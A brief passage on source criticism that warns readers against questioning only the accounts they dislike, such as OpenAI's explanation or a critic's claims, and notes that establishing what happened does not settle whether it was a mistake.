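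Readers may also apply the questions only to accounts they dislike. A reader who distrusts OpenAI will readily consider how lawyers may have shaped its explanation, but may forget to ask where a critic got his information. Starting with the account one finds most convincing reduces this risk but can't remove it.

Finally, the method can establish what happened without settling whether it was a mistake, which also depends on judgements about goals and alternatives.
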